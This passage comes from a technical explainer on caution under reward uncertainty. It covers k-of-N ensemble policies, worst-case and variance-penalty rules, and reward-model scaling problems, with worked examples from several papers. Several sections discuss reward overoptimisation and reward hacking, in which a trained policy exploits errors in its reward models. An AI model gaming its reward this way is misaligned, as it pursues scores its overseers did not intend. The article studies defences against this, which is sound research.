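| 0.25 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 92.37% | 7.63% | 0.00% |

With a help reward of 0.1, the cautious policy never asked for help, yet it guessed wrong about twice as often as 10-of-10 (1.17% against 0.61%). A likely reason is hedging, as in the earlier coin toss between "six" and "zero". If the 20 networks in a draw split between two labels for a badly written digit, a coin toss is worth 0.5 under all of them, which beats a help reward of 0.1 or 0.25 and equals one of 0.5. If they split between more labels, the hedge is worth less, and with a help reward of 0.25 the agent should start asking once there are more than four. With a help reward of 0.1, even a hedge over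 all ten digits is as good as help. This explanation fits the table well, since the wrong guesses disappear when the help reward is 0.5.

As the help reward rose, the share of digits the agent labelled correctly fell by more than six points. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that accuracy improved, which is true of the guesses the agent made.

### Caution when no action is safe

A designer could solve the basic task without k-of-N by detecting unfamiliar images and asking for help on all of them. The next task rules this out by removing the help action. The agent chooses among the ten digits, numbered a = 0 to 9, with rewards

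$$r(a) = \begin{cases} a+1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the correct digit} \\ -\dfrac{a+2}{9} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Choosing 0 therefore earns 1 or loses about 0.22, while choosing 9 earns 10 or loses about 1.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every action has the same mean reward:

$$\frac{1}{10}(a+1) - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{a+2}{9} = -\frac{1}{10}$$

The standard deviation is about nine times as large for 9 as for 0, which makes this task a cleaner test of risk aversion than the basic one. In the basic task, a risk-neutral agent with sensible beliefs about a shoe would ask for help whenever it was available, but here it would have no reason to prefer a low number to a high one.

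In both versions of the task, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower numbers on average on clothing than the 10-of-10 policy and the single network. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that 5-of-10 fell in between. The differences on letters were smaller in the all-images version, but the policies came in the same order.

The average number chosen is an imperfect measure of caution, because always choosing 0 is not the safest policy. Suppose the agent thinks any digit could be correct and cares only about the worst case. Always choosing 0 guarantees no more than −0.22, but the agent can guarantee −0.1 by picking each digit a with probability proportional to 1/(10a + 11). It then picks 0 about 33% of the time and 9 about 4% of the time, and its average choice is 2.5, compared with 4.5 for an agent that picks uniformly at random. An average below 2.5 therefore does not necessarily indicate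 more caution.

When training the networks for this task, the researchers also divided the squared error for action a by (a + 1)². Otherwise, actions with large rewards would dominate training. The same percentage error then counts about equally for every action, so the networks can differ by larger absolute amounts on high numbers. This adjustment contains no information about safety, but it probably affects where the networks disagree, and so how strongly the agent prefers low numbers.

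### Help that is only sometimes available

The third task keeps these rewards and adds a help action whose value depends on a signal shown with the image. If the signal is on, help earns 0.05, which is better than any wrong guess and worse than any correct one. If it is off, help earns −11/9, the same as wrongly choosing 9 and the lowest reward in the task. An agent that had only learned to choose help on strange images, regardless of the signal, would do badly on this task.

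The policies with k below N passed this test. When the signal was on, they asked for help on unfamiliar images much more often than the 10-of-10 policy and the single network did. When it was off, they never asked for help and chose lower numbers instead. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied the reward for available help from 0.02 to 0.2, the agents asked for help more often as the reward increased.

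But caution was much more expensive on familiar digits than in the basic task. These figures are for the single-image version, with wrong guesses again worked out by subtraction:

| Policy | Correct, help available | Help | Wrong | Correct, help unavailable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 99.28% | 0.07% | 0.65% | 99.31% | 0.69% |
| 5-of-10 | 98.80% | 0.05% | 1.15% | 99.06% | 0.94% |
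| 1-of-10 | 90.68% | 3.25% | 6.07% | 92.18% | 7.82% |
| 1-of-20 | 84.13% | 10.42% | 5.45% | 88.54% | 11.46% |

When help was unavailable, the cautious 1-of-20 policy mislabelled more than one digit in nine, about 17 times the rate of 10-of-10, even though these were the images most familiar to it.

Hedging could again explain much of this, because the uneven rewards make hedging worse. Suppose 15% of the networks misread an untidy 9 as a 4. A draw of 20 networks then contains at least one that reads it as a 4 96% of the time. Always choosing 9 would earn −1.22 under the networks that read a 4, and always choosing 4 would earn −0.67 under the rest. The best 1-of-20 policy chooses 4 about two-thirds of the time, which is worth roughly 2.9 under either reading. So it usually gives the answer that 85% of the networks score as wrong. The 5-of-10 policy always chooses 9, because one or two networks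 that read a 4, among the five that score the policy lowest, do not outweigh a possible reward of 10.

This doesn't explain the requests for help, since a hedge worth 2.9 is far better than 0.05. The requests probably come from digits that some networks rate poorly under *every* label, which can happen because training doesn't force a network to predict that exactly one label is correct.

The all-images version lost fewer correct labels, with 1-of-20 getting 97.50% right when help was available, but its results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation was 3.11 points, compared with 0.01 for 10-of-10. For the earlier task without a help action, the paper says that all policies labelled nearly all familiar digits correctly but gives no figures. The rewards for the digit actions are the same in both tasks, so the 88.54% above makes that statement doubtful for the single-image policies.

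### Too little training data

In these tasks the agent has to learn which action is safe, so with too little data it should fail to become cautious. To test this, Mohammedalamen and colleagues returned to the basic task and trained networks on 1%, 10% or 100% of the 60,000 digit images. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, because otherwise a single example could have been enough for a network to learn the constant reward for help.

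With 6,000 images, lowering k made the agent more cautious on clothing and letters, and the effect was stronger than with all 60,000. With 600 images, lowering k did not make the agent more cautious on either.

The researchers say the failure occurred because 600 images are too few for the networks to learn that asking for help gives a small but consistent reward. If the networks' predictions for asking about a shoe ranged from 0 to 0.5, the lowest of 20 predictions would usually be close to 0, no better than the lowest prediction for a guess. The agent would then be equally pessimistic about every action and have no reason to ask.

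The training schedule may have contributed to this disagreement. The networks trained on 600 images went through them 10,000 times, compared with 100 times for the full set. The noise in each reward stayed fixed throughout, so these networks had many chances to memorise it. The experiment changed the amount of data and the number of repetitions together, so it does not separate their effects.

Caution was stronger with 10% of the data than with all of it, and the researchers don't say why. One possibility is that training on more digits makes the networks more alike even on pictures that are not digits, while 6,000 digits are already enough for them to learn the value of help.

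The results on familiar digits show a different problem with small data sets:

| Training images | Single network, correct | 10-of-10, correct | 10-of-10, wrong | 1-of-20, correct | 1-of-20, help | 1-of-20, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 89.43% | 96.11% | 3.60% | 86.96% | 5.80% | 7.24% |
| 6,000 | 94.96% | 98.68% | 1.21% | 88.78% | 9.08% | 2.14% |
| 60,000 | 98.23% | 99.37% | 0.61% | 96.61% | 2.47% | 0.92% |

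The k-of-N columns are for the single-image version. With 600 images, 1-of-20 asked for help on familiar digits 20 times as often as 10-of-10, so lowering k still had an effect. But it also doubled the rate of wrong guesses and brought no benefit on unfamiliar images. The 10-of-10 policy was much more accurate than a typical single network, particularly with little data, so an ensemble can be worth training even if the designer wants no risk aversion.

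With noisy rewards, 1-of-20 made more wrong guesses than 10-of-10 at every training set size, but it made fewer in the noiseless task with the same help reward. The drop in wrong guesses on familiar digits is therefore fragile.

### Driving past unfamiliar obstacles

In the driving game, the agent has to plan ahead. The car moves at 0 to 3 spaces per step along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The agent can accelerate, brake, cruise or change lanes to the left or right. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, and loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It can see two spaces ahead, so at full speed it may hit an obstacle that was not yet visible.

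During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, and the networks learn from every possible transition in that setting. The researchers then put obstacles on the road. Networks that fit the training data perfectly can still make different predictions here, because the data fit both a penalty for hitting obstacles anywhere and a penalty only for hitting them in a ditch.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues set N to 20 and k to 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20. The 20-of-20 policy is the average case, 10-of-20 is a worst-half policy and 2-of-20 is a worst-tenth policy. They charted average speed, collision frequency and collision speed over five runs. The policies that were not risk-averse almost always drove at full speed, as they would on the familiar road. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds.

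Changing lanes loses the agent one space of progress, so to a first approximation a risk-neutral agent will swerve around a visible obstacle only if the average predicted penalty for hitting it is more than 1. If one network in ten predicts the full penalty of 6 at top speed and the others predict none, the average is 0.6 and the agent drives straight over the obstacle. A 1-of-20 agent will nearly always draw at least one network that predicts the penalty, so it will swerve. It also has a reason to slow down before it sees an obstacle, because the predicted penalty at speed 1 is at most 2.

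Slower driving also covers less distance. If the obstacles were harmless, like shadows or painted lines, the average-case agent would have been right to ignore them. We consider the cautious behaviour better because we know the consequences of hitting an obstacle, information the agent lacks.

Small tasks like these let researchers control exactly what is unfamiliar and see which actions change, but they leave out much of what makes real driving hard. Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their paper with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow changes both how the road looks and how the car handles, but in their experiments the agent always knows exactly how the car will move. The experiments show that k-of-N can make an agent cautious without anyone telling it which actions are safe. They don't compare k-of-N with any other method for producing caution, such as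 a penalty for disagreement between networks, so they leave open whether a simpler rule would work as well.

### Where the worst-half policy falls

The mean percentile of 5-of-10 is roughly midway between those of 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, but on familiar digits 5-of-10 behaves much more like 10-of-10, the average case. In the basic single-image task, accuracy falls by 1.44 points from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10, but by only 0.32 points, or 22% of that drop, from 10-of-10 to 5-of-10. With noisy rewards, the share is between 18% and 24% for all three training-set sizes. In the task where help is available, it is only 6%.

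Mohammedalamen and Bowling found a different pattern in a task where a robot moves around a room watering plants. The robot sees its rewards in only one half of the room. The other half also contains unfamiliar types of plants. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, and watering a cactus gives −1. The robot's policy is a neural network instead of a table.

A robot that relied on one reward model watered one unfamiliar type of plant 4.01 times per episode on average, about as often as it watered ordinary plants in that half of the room. Three channels encode each type of plant, and this type's encoding is the exact inverse of a cactus's, so the model may have assigned watering it an even higher reward than watering an ordinary plant. The worst-half policy (5-of-10) was almost as cautious with this type as the worst-tenth policy (1-of-10), watering it 20% as often as the single-model robot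 did, compared with 19% for the worst-tenth policy. Both policies watered ordinary plants slightly more than the single-model robot did.

This result is weaker than it looks. Even with 30 random seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the single-model robot runs from 0.81 to 8.02 waterings. That robot watered the other four unfamiliar types at most 0.1 times per episode, so a cautious policy had few waterings to prevent. An appendix reports that the 10-of-10 policy also watered unfamiliar plants less often than the single-model robot did, so part of the reduction comes from averaging.

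Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the k-of-N policies only in the room with unfamiliar plants. A test in another of their rooms would have been more informative, because the right answer there is known. In that room, cacti appear only where the robot cannot see its rewards, and the single-model robot waters them about as often as it waters plants. Watering a cactus lowers the true reward by 1 each time, so the effect of caution on the true reward would be easy to measure.

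The digit and watering results need not conflict, because a policy changes its choice only when the risky action's score falls below the safe action's value. In the invented shoe example, the worst-half policy still guessed because the average of the five lowest predictions was above the value of help. Now suppose ten models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9 for watering a strange plant, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The average is 0.07, so the average-case robot waters the plant. The worst-half score is −0.5 and the worst-tenth score is −0.9, so the robots using those scores leave it alone.

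## What is ranked, and on what scale

In the basic digit task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, ranking the networks separately for each clothing image instead of once for the whole collection raised the 1-of-20 policy's use of help from 29% to 89%. Rules for language models often go further and pick the worst model for each response. So "the worst reward models" can mean the worst for a whole collection of inputs, for a single input, or for a single response.

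### One worst model or many

The difference is easiest to see with k = 1 and a fixed set of models. Let x be a situation, such as an image, a prompt or a state, and let p(x) be how often it comes up. Let y be an action or response. An agent can choose the worst model once for the whole policy, once per situation, or once per response:

$$J_{\text{policy}}(\pi) = \min_i \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

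$$J_{\text{situation}}(\pi) = \sum_x p(x)\, \min_i \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

$$J_{\text{response}}(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \min_i r_i(x,y)$$

For any policy, the response-level score is at most the situation-level score, which is at most the policy-level score. To prove the second inequality, let u_i(x) be the policy's value in situation x under model i. For any one model j, the lowest of the values u_i(x) is at most u_j(x) in every situation. Averaging over situations gives

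$$\sum_x p(x)\,\min_i u_i(x) \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\,u_j(x)$$

The left side does not depend on j, so this holds for every model, including the one with the lowest average. The average of the minima therefore never exceeds the minimum of the averages. The two are equal only if one model is lowest in every situation that can occur. The same argument, with responses in place of situations, proves the first inequality. It also works for k above 1, with sets of k models in place of single models.

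Asking for help is worth about 0.25 under every model, so its score doesn't depend on how the agent ranks the models. The score of a guess falls as the ranking becomes finer. Suppose ten models each predict 1 for the guess on nine of ten clothing images and 0 on the other, which is a different image for each model. Guessing on all ten images averages 0.9 under every model, so an agent that ranks the models once always guesses. But on each image one model predicts 0, so an agent that ranks the models separately for each image always asks for help.

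This effect is stronger in large collections of images. Suppose the networks' predictions for a guess are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 on each image, and their errors are independent from one image to the next. On one image, the lowest of 20 predictions is on average 0.75 below the mean. Averaged over 10,000 images, the lowest of the 20 networks is only 0.0075 below the mean, so the 1-of-20 agent behaves almost like the average-case agent. A network can stay well below the mean only if it tends to rate guesses low on many images at once. Some networks probably do, since the all-images policy became more cautious as k/N fell.

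In robust planning, an uncertainty set is *rectangular* if an adversary can choose the worst case in each state independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that this property is what lets a planner solve the problem one state at a time, with a version of the standard Bellman equation, whatever the rewards, starting states and discount factor. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a planner uses this method on rewards that are linked across states, it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. With ten reward models and three states, this set includes all 1,000 ways of choosing a model for each state's rewards, although the belief contains only ten reward functions.

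The extra caution can be large. Gadot and colleagues consider reward functions whose squared errors, summed over all states and actions, are at most α². If a policy visits 100 states equally often and takes one action in each, the worst such reward function lowers its value by α/10. If the error can instead be as large as α in every state at once, the worst case lowers the value by α.

### What a mixture is worth

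The two models from the earlier example disagree about a shoe. One predicts 1 for "six" and 0 for "zero", and the other predicts the reverse. Both predict 0.25 for help. This time the agent uses both models directly instead of drawing from them.

| Policy | First model | Second model | Policy-level minimum | Response-level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "six" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "zero" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
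| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always help | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the agent says "six" with probability q, its value is q under the first model and 1 − q under the second. The policy-level minimum is the smaller of the two, which is highest at q = 0.5. The response-level minimum gives each digit a score of 0 before the agent mixes them, so every mixture also scores 0. With only one situation, the situation-level score equals the policy-level score.

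The response-level agent therefore asks for help, although under both models the even mixture is worth twice as much as asking. Ranking the models separately for each situation can lead to the same kind of mistake. Suppose the first model predicts 1 for a guess on a shoe and 0 for a guess on a coat, and the second predicts the reverse. If the two images are equally common, guessing on both is worth 0.5 under either model. An agent that ranks the models image by image scores each guess 0 and asks for help. The policy-level minimum never leads to such a choice, because a policy that is worth more than another under every model also has a higher minimum.

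The response-level rule can still be defended. A person who asks one question gets one response, not an average, and a designer may not want to randomize between two answers that are each rated terrible by at least one model in the ensemble. The response-level rule is also easier to use because it gives every response a score, so ordinary training methods work unchanged. The policy-level rule must first estimate the policy's average value under each model.

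Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the policy-level minimum to language models without an ensemble. They treat only the last layer of one reward model as uncertain. The reward is then the product of a weight vector and an *embedding* e, the list of numbers by which the network represents a prompt and response. The adversary can choose any weights in a region around the trained ones. The worst choice lowers the policy's value by

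$$b\sqrt{\bar e^{\top} M^{-1} \bar e}$$

where ē is the policy's average embedding, b sets the size of the region, and M summarises the embeddings in the training data, so directions that the data rarely cover count for more. A response-level rule would apply the same formula to each response's own embedding and average the penalties. If the policy produces two responses equally often and their embeddings point in exactly opposite directions, each response has a penalty but the average embedding is zero, so the policy has none. This is the same hedge as the even mixture of "six" and "zero". Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

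Ranking once per policy makes sense if the true reward function is close to one of the models. If it is not, recombining the models can help. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer had considered only maps with dirt, grass and targets, but the agent later faced maps with lava. The agent sampled many reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour on the original maps, then planned for the worst of them.

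Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared choosing one worst reward function for the whole route with choosing a new one at each step, and found the per-step minimum substantially more robust. They suggest this is because their inference was only approximate. To guard against every dangerous kind of terrain, the per-route minimum needs a single sampled reward function that rates them all badly, while the per-step minimum only needs each kind to be rated badly by some sample. If there are five dangerous kinds and each sample has an independent 10% chance of rating each one badly, only one sample in 100,000 rates all five badly, but a set of 100 samples almost always contains a bad rating for each.

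### Where each model puts zero

All three rankings compare numbers from different models, so the models need a common scale. The digit networks had one because they learned from observed rewards, but models trained on comparisons do not. The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding any constant C(x) to every reward for prompt x fits the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the constants differ between models, the minimum and median across models are "meaningless".

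Suppose model 1 gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, while model 2 gives A 0.5 and B 2.5. Adding a constant to both of model 2's rewards changes nothing about the preferences it predicts:

| Added to model 2 | Mean for A | Mean for B | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Choice by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| +1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | A |
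| +3 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| −3 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | −0.5 | B |

B's mean is 0.5 higher than A's in every row. B also has the higher minimum until the constant passes 0.5, after which A does. In the last two rows, one model gives the lower reward to both responses, so the minimum is always that model's reward. A variance penalty is also sensitive to the constant. If a rule subtracts half the variance from the mean, A scores 0.97 and B scores 1.47 in the first row, but in the second A scores 1.72 and B still scores 1.47.

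The same thing happens at the policy level. If the models' average constants differ by much more than the policies' values do, the same k models give the lowest values for every policy. The k-of-N policy is then the average-case policy for those k models. It ignores the other models and is not cautious at all. The coherence property that lets an agent add a constant to a score does not prevent this, because it applies only when the constant is the same under every model.

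Reward models can also differ in the spread of their scores. In principle, comparisons determine the size of a difference in score, since a difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. But Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if one response always wins, the formula gives an infinite difference. Preference data often contain only one comparison per pair, so a model's spread depends partly on when training stopped.

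Suppose one model gives A and B rewards of 1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 1. A and B then tie on both the minimum and the mean. If the second model's rewards are tripled to −3 and 3, both rules choose B. Changing the spread of one model's rewards can therefore change which option the mean favors, although adding a constant to them cannot.

### Choosing a common zero

Each remedy for the offset problem sets the zero point somewhere. Applied to the two responses in the table, they give different answers:

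| Zero point for each model | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reward for A | 0 | −1 | A |
| Its reward for B | −2 | 0 | B |
| Its average over A and B | −1 | −0.5 | B |
| The same average, with spreads made equal | −1 | −1 | tie |

Adding a constant to one model's scores changes none of these results. But the first two rows show that subtracting the score of a *reference response* gives that response an advantage. The reference always scores 0, and another response can beat it only if every model rates it above the reference. This advantage is reasonable if the reference is a safe default and arbitrary otherwise.

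Eisenstein and colleagues set the zero during training, by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^{+}) + r(x,y^{-})\big)^2$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. Adding C to both rewards changes their sum but not their difference, so even a tiny η determines C. In effect, each model learns to put zero halfway between the two responses, as in the third row. The penalty does not change the spread. On new prompts, the zero point depends on how well the model generalises.

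*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also centres the rewards prompt by prompt. It subtracts each model's average reward for the recorded responses to a prompt, then takes each response's lowest centred reward across the models. This requires recorded responses for every prompt.

*Standardising* adjusts both offset and spread. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract each model's mean score on a separate set of examples and divide by a scale factor for that model. They warn that this leaves offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose one model scores every coding answer 1 too high and every poem 1 too low, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, each model's offsets average zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove them. The response-level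 minimum still tends to be the second model's score on coding and the first model's on poetry. The offsets also add 1 to the variance between the models on every prompt, which can be mistaken for uncertainty about the responses.

Equalising the spreads can also discard information. A model may give similar rewards to all responses because it has learned little about them, and dividing by its small spread magnifies its noise.

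A policy-level ranking needs only one zero point per model, whereas a response-level ranking needs one per model for every prompt. Fisch and colleagues subtract a reference policy's average reward under each model, then maximise the smallest improvement across a family of models. Zhang and colleagues do the same within their region of possible weights, using reference responses that people have marked as good or that the original language model produced. The reference policy has an improvement of zero under every model, so the best policy, if the agent can find it, scores at least as high as the reference under every model in the set.

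A response-level minimum gives no such guarantee. Suppose the reference policy answers "six" half the time and "zero" half the time, so its average reward is 0.5 under both models. After subtracting 0.5, each digit has a reward of 0.5 under one model and −0.5 under the other, so its minimum reward is −0.5. A policy identical to the reference therefore scores −0.5, although it is no worse than the reference under either model.

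### Regret and the choice of baseline

Subtracting a baseline policy's value also changes which reward functions count as bad. Suppose a long route crosses six white cells, and a short one crosses two white cells and one red cell. Under the first reward function, each white cell gives a reward of −3 and each red cell gives −4. Under the second, each white cell gives −1 and each red cell gives −7.

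| Measure | Long route, lower value | Short route, lower value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −18 | −10 | short |
| Reward minus that of the long route | 0 | −3 | long |
| Reward minus that of the better route | −8 | −3 | short |

When routes are ranked by total reward, the worst case for both is the reward function that penalises all ground heavily. If the baseline is a demonstrator who took the long route, that function no longer counts against the long route, because the demonstrator would have received the same penalty. The worst case for the short route is now the function that penalises red especially heavily. This is why BROIL avoided red completely when Brown and colleagues measured regret against the demonstrator. In the last row, which measures regret against the best route under each reward function, the short route again ranks first in the worst case. The short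 route has the best average in all three rows, because the baseline shifts every policy's mean by the same amount.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the same problem in inverse reward design, where a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Adding a constant to the features on the designer's original maps doesn't affect which weights the agent considers likely, and adding one on the new map doesn't affect the route with the highest average reward. But it can change the route with the best worst case. They write that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", and tested three baselines:

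- *The initial state.* Its value is zero under every reward function, so when the agent is very uncertain, it tends to stay where it is.
- *The training features.* The zero point is what the agent would have encountered by following the designer's reward function on the original maps, so an uncertain agent tries to reproduce that experience.
- *All possible routes.* The agent subtracts log Z, where Z adds up the exponential of the reward over every route. A route then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under each reward function, however generous that function is overall.

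The third baseline has a counterpart in language-model training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy π implies a reward of β log(π/π_ref) for each response, where π_ref is the original policy and β controls how far training can move π from it. It follows from Fisch and colleagues' formulas that this implied reward equals an ordinary reward minus β log Z(x), where the sum in Z(x) is now over responses to the prompt, weighted by the original policy. An ensemble of DPO policies therefore already has a zero point for each prompt, but it depends on the spread of each model's rewards.

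Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison on small grid maps to choose a planning method for their main experiment, and the training features worked best. They think this was because the new maps resembled the training maps apart from the lava, so the agent could usually find a route like those it would have taken in training. They expect the best baseline to depend on the situation. On a map with no familiar route, staying put might be a better baseline.

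## Minimum and variance-penalty rules in language-model training

Training algorithms for language models usually expect one reward for each response, so an ensemble needs a rule that turns several rewards into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and three colleagues, compares three such rules. If r_i(x, y) is the reward that model i gives response y to prompt x, and M is the number of models, the rules are

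$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i(x,y)$$

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

$$R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(r_i(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The constant λ sets how much disagreement costs. Coste and colleagues call the per-response minimum *worst-case optimisation* and the variance penalty *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*.

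The mean is the response-level version of k = N. The minimum over five models resembles 1-of-5 applied to each response, except that the same five models are used throughout training instead of being redrawn. If all five score a response too high, that error therefore persists.

The variance penalty does not correspond to any k. Suppose five reward models all give response A a reward of 1. Four of them also give response B a reward of 1, and the fifth gives it 4. No model gives A the higher reward, B has the higher mean (1.6 against 1), and their minimums are equal. But B's rewards have a variance of 1.44, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 0.88, which is less than A's score and less than any reward B received. The rule therefore lacks the first property of a coherent score, that a policy never scores lower for doing better under some models and no worse under the rest. Once a model's reward is more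 than 1/(2λ) above the mean, raising it further lowers the score. There is some justification for this, since one unusually high reward can be a sign that a response exploits an error in that model.

The minimum and the variance penalty also scale differently with the amount of disagreement. If the five rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average 1.16σ below the mean, while the variance penalty averages 0.8λσ². With λ = 0.5, the minimum therefore gives the lower score on average until σ reaches about 2.9. Doubling every reward doubles the gap between the mean and the minimum but quadruples the variance penalty, so a λ chosen for one ensemble may not suit another whose rewards are on a different scale.

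### Five reward models and a gold judge

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large gold reward model stands in for human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and scored two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data they flipped 25% of the resulting preferences, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million.

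The first experiment used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, and took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. The mean, minimum and variance-penalty rules all beat a typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Caution mattered when the labels were noisy, because the gold score eventually fell with the mean rule but not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

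They also trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. PPO for language models usually includes a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward for a response as the policy makes it more likely than it was originally. Without this penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

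A likely explanation is that a KL penalty discourages every departure from the original policy, including real improvements, while the ensemble rules mainly discourage those that the reward models disagree about. Consistent with this, with noisy labels the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

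Four models did noticeably better than three, a fifth added little, and most reasonable values of λ worked. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy. But these models were small even by 2023 standards, and many of the PPO comparisons used only one training run per setting. Eisenstein and colleagues found in experiments the same year that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, and no rule that uses only the members' scores can detect an error that all the members share.

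Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one shared network with three linear output layers and took the lowest of the three outputs. With 1.3 billion parameters in the reward model and 6.7 billion in the gold model, this worked about as well as three separate reward models. The three outputs depend on the same internal features, so if those features are misleading, all three may be wrong at once.

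### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that might come from an ensemble. An adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is

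$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}$$

To find the minimum, let Z be the mean of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/β)/Z, which gives low rewards more probability than p does. Writing p in terms of Q* shows that, for every Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = -\beta \log Z + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$$

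KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary's best choice is Q*. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

In finance this is the *entropic risk measure*. If M models are equally likely and the lowest reward is r_min, the mean of exp(−r/β) is at most exp(−r_min/β) and at least 1/M of that. It follows that

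$$r_{\min} \;\le\; \tilde r \;\le\; r_{\min} + \beta \log M$$

As β shrinks towards zero, the effective reward approaches the minimum. For large β, a series expansion is more useful:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards, and κ₃ measures their skew. As β grows, every term except the mean vanishes. The first two terms give the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and the later terms are all zero if p is normal.

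Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspicious response highly and two of which rate it poorly. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2, the mean is 1.2.

| β | Effective reward | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At β = 1, the variance penalty is less cautious than the full formula because it ignores the skew. At β = 0.1, its score falls far below every model's reward. The full formula's score can't fall below the lowest reward, because the adversary can at worst move all the probability there, but the variance penalty has no such limit. With five models, the lowest reward is at most 2σ below the mean, so the variance penalty's score is below all five rewards whenever σ is greater than 2/λ.

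A score lower than every ensemble member's can be reasonable. If the five models are a sample from a wider belief, a sixth model would give the response the lowest score about one time in six. But a score of −11.60 is hard to defend when the rewards run from −2 to 2.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form for small ensembles. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and the later terms are harder to estimate. They suggest setting β equal to the KL penalty coefficient used in training, so that λ needs no tuning. With the coefficient of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, at least a hundred times the values of 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments. The score would then fall below all five rewards once their standard deviation exceeded 0.04. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient play different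 roles and need not be equal. Their paper is theoretical, so the default still needs testing.

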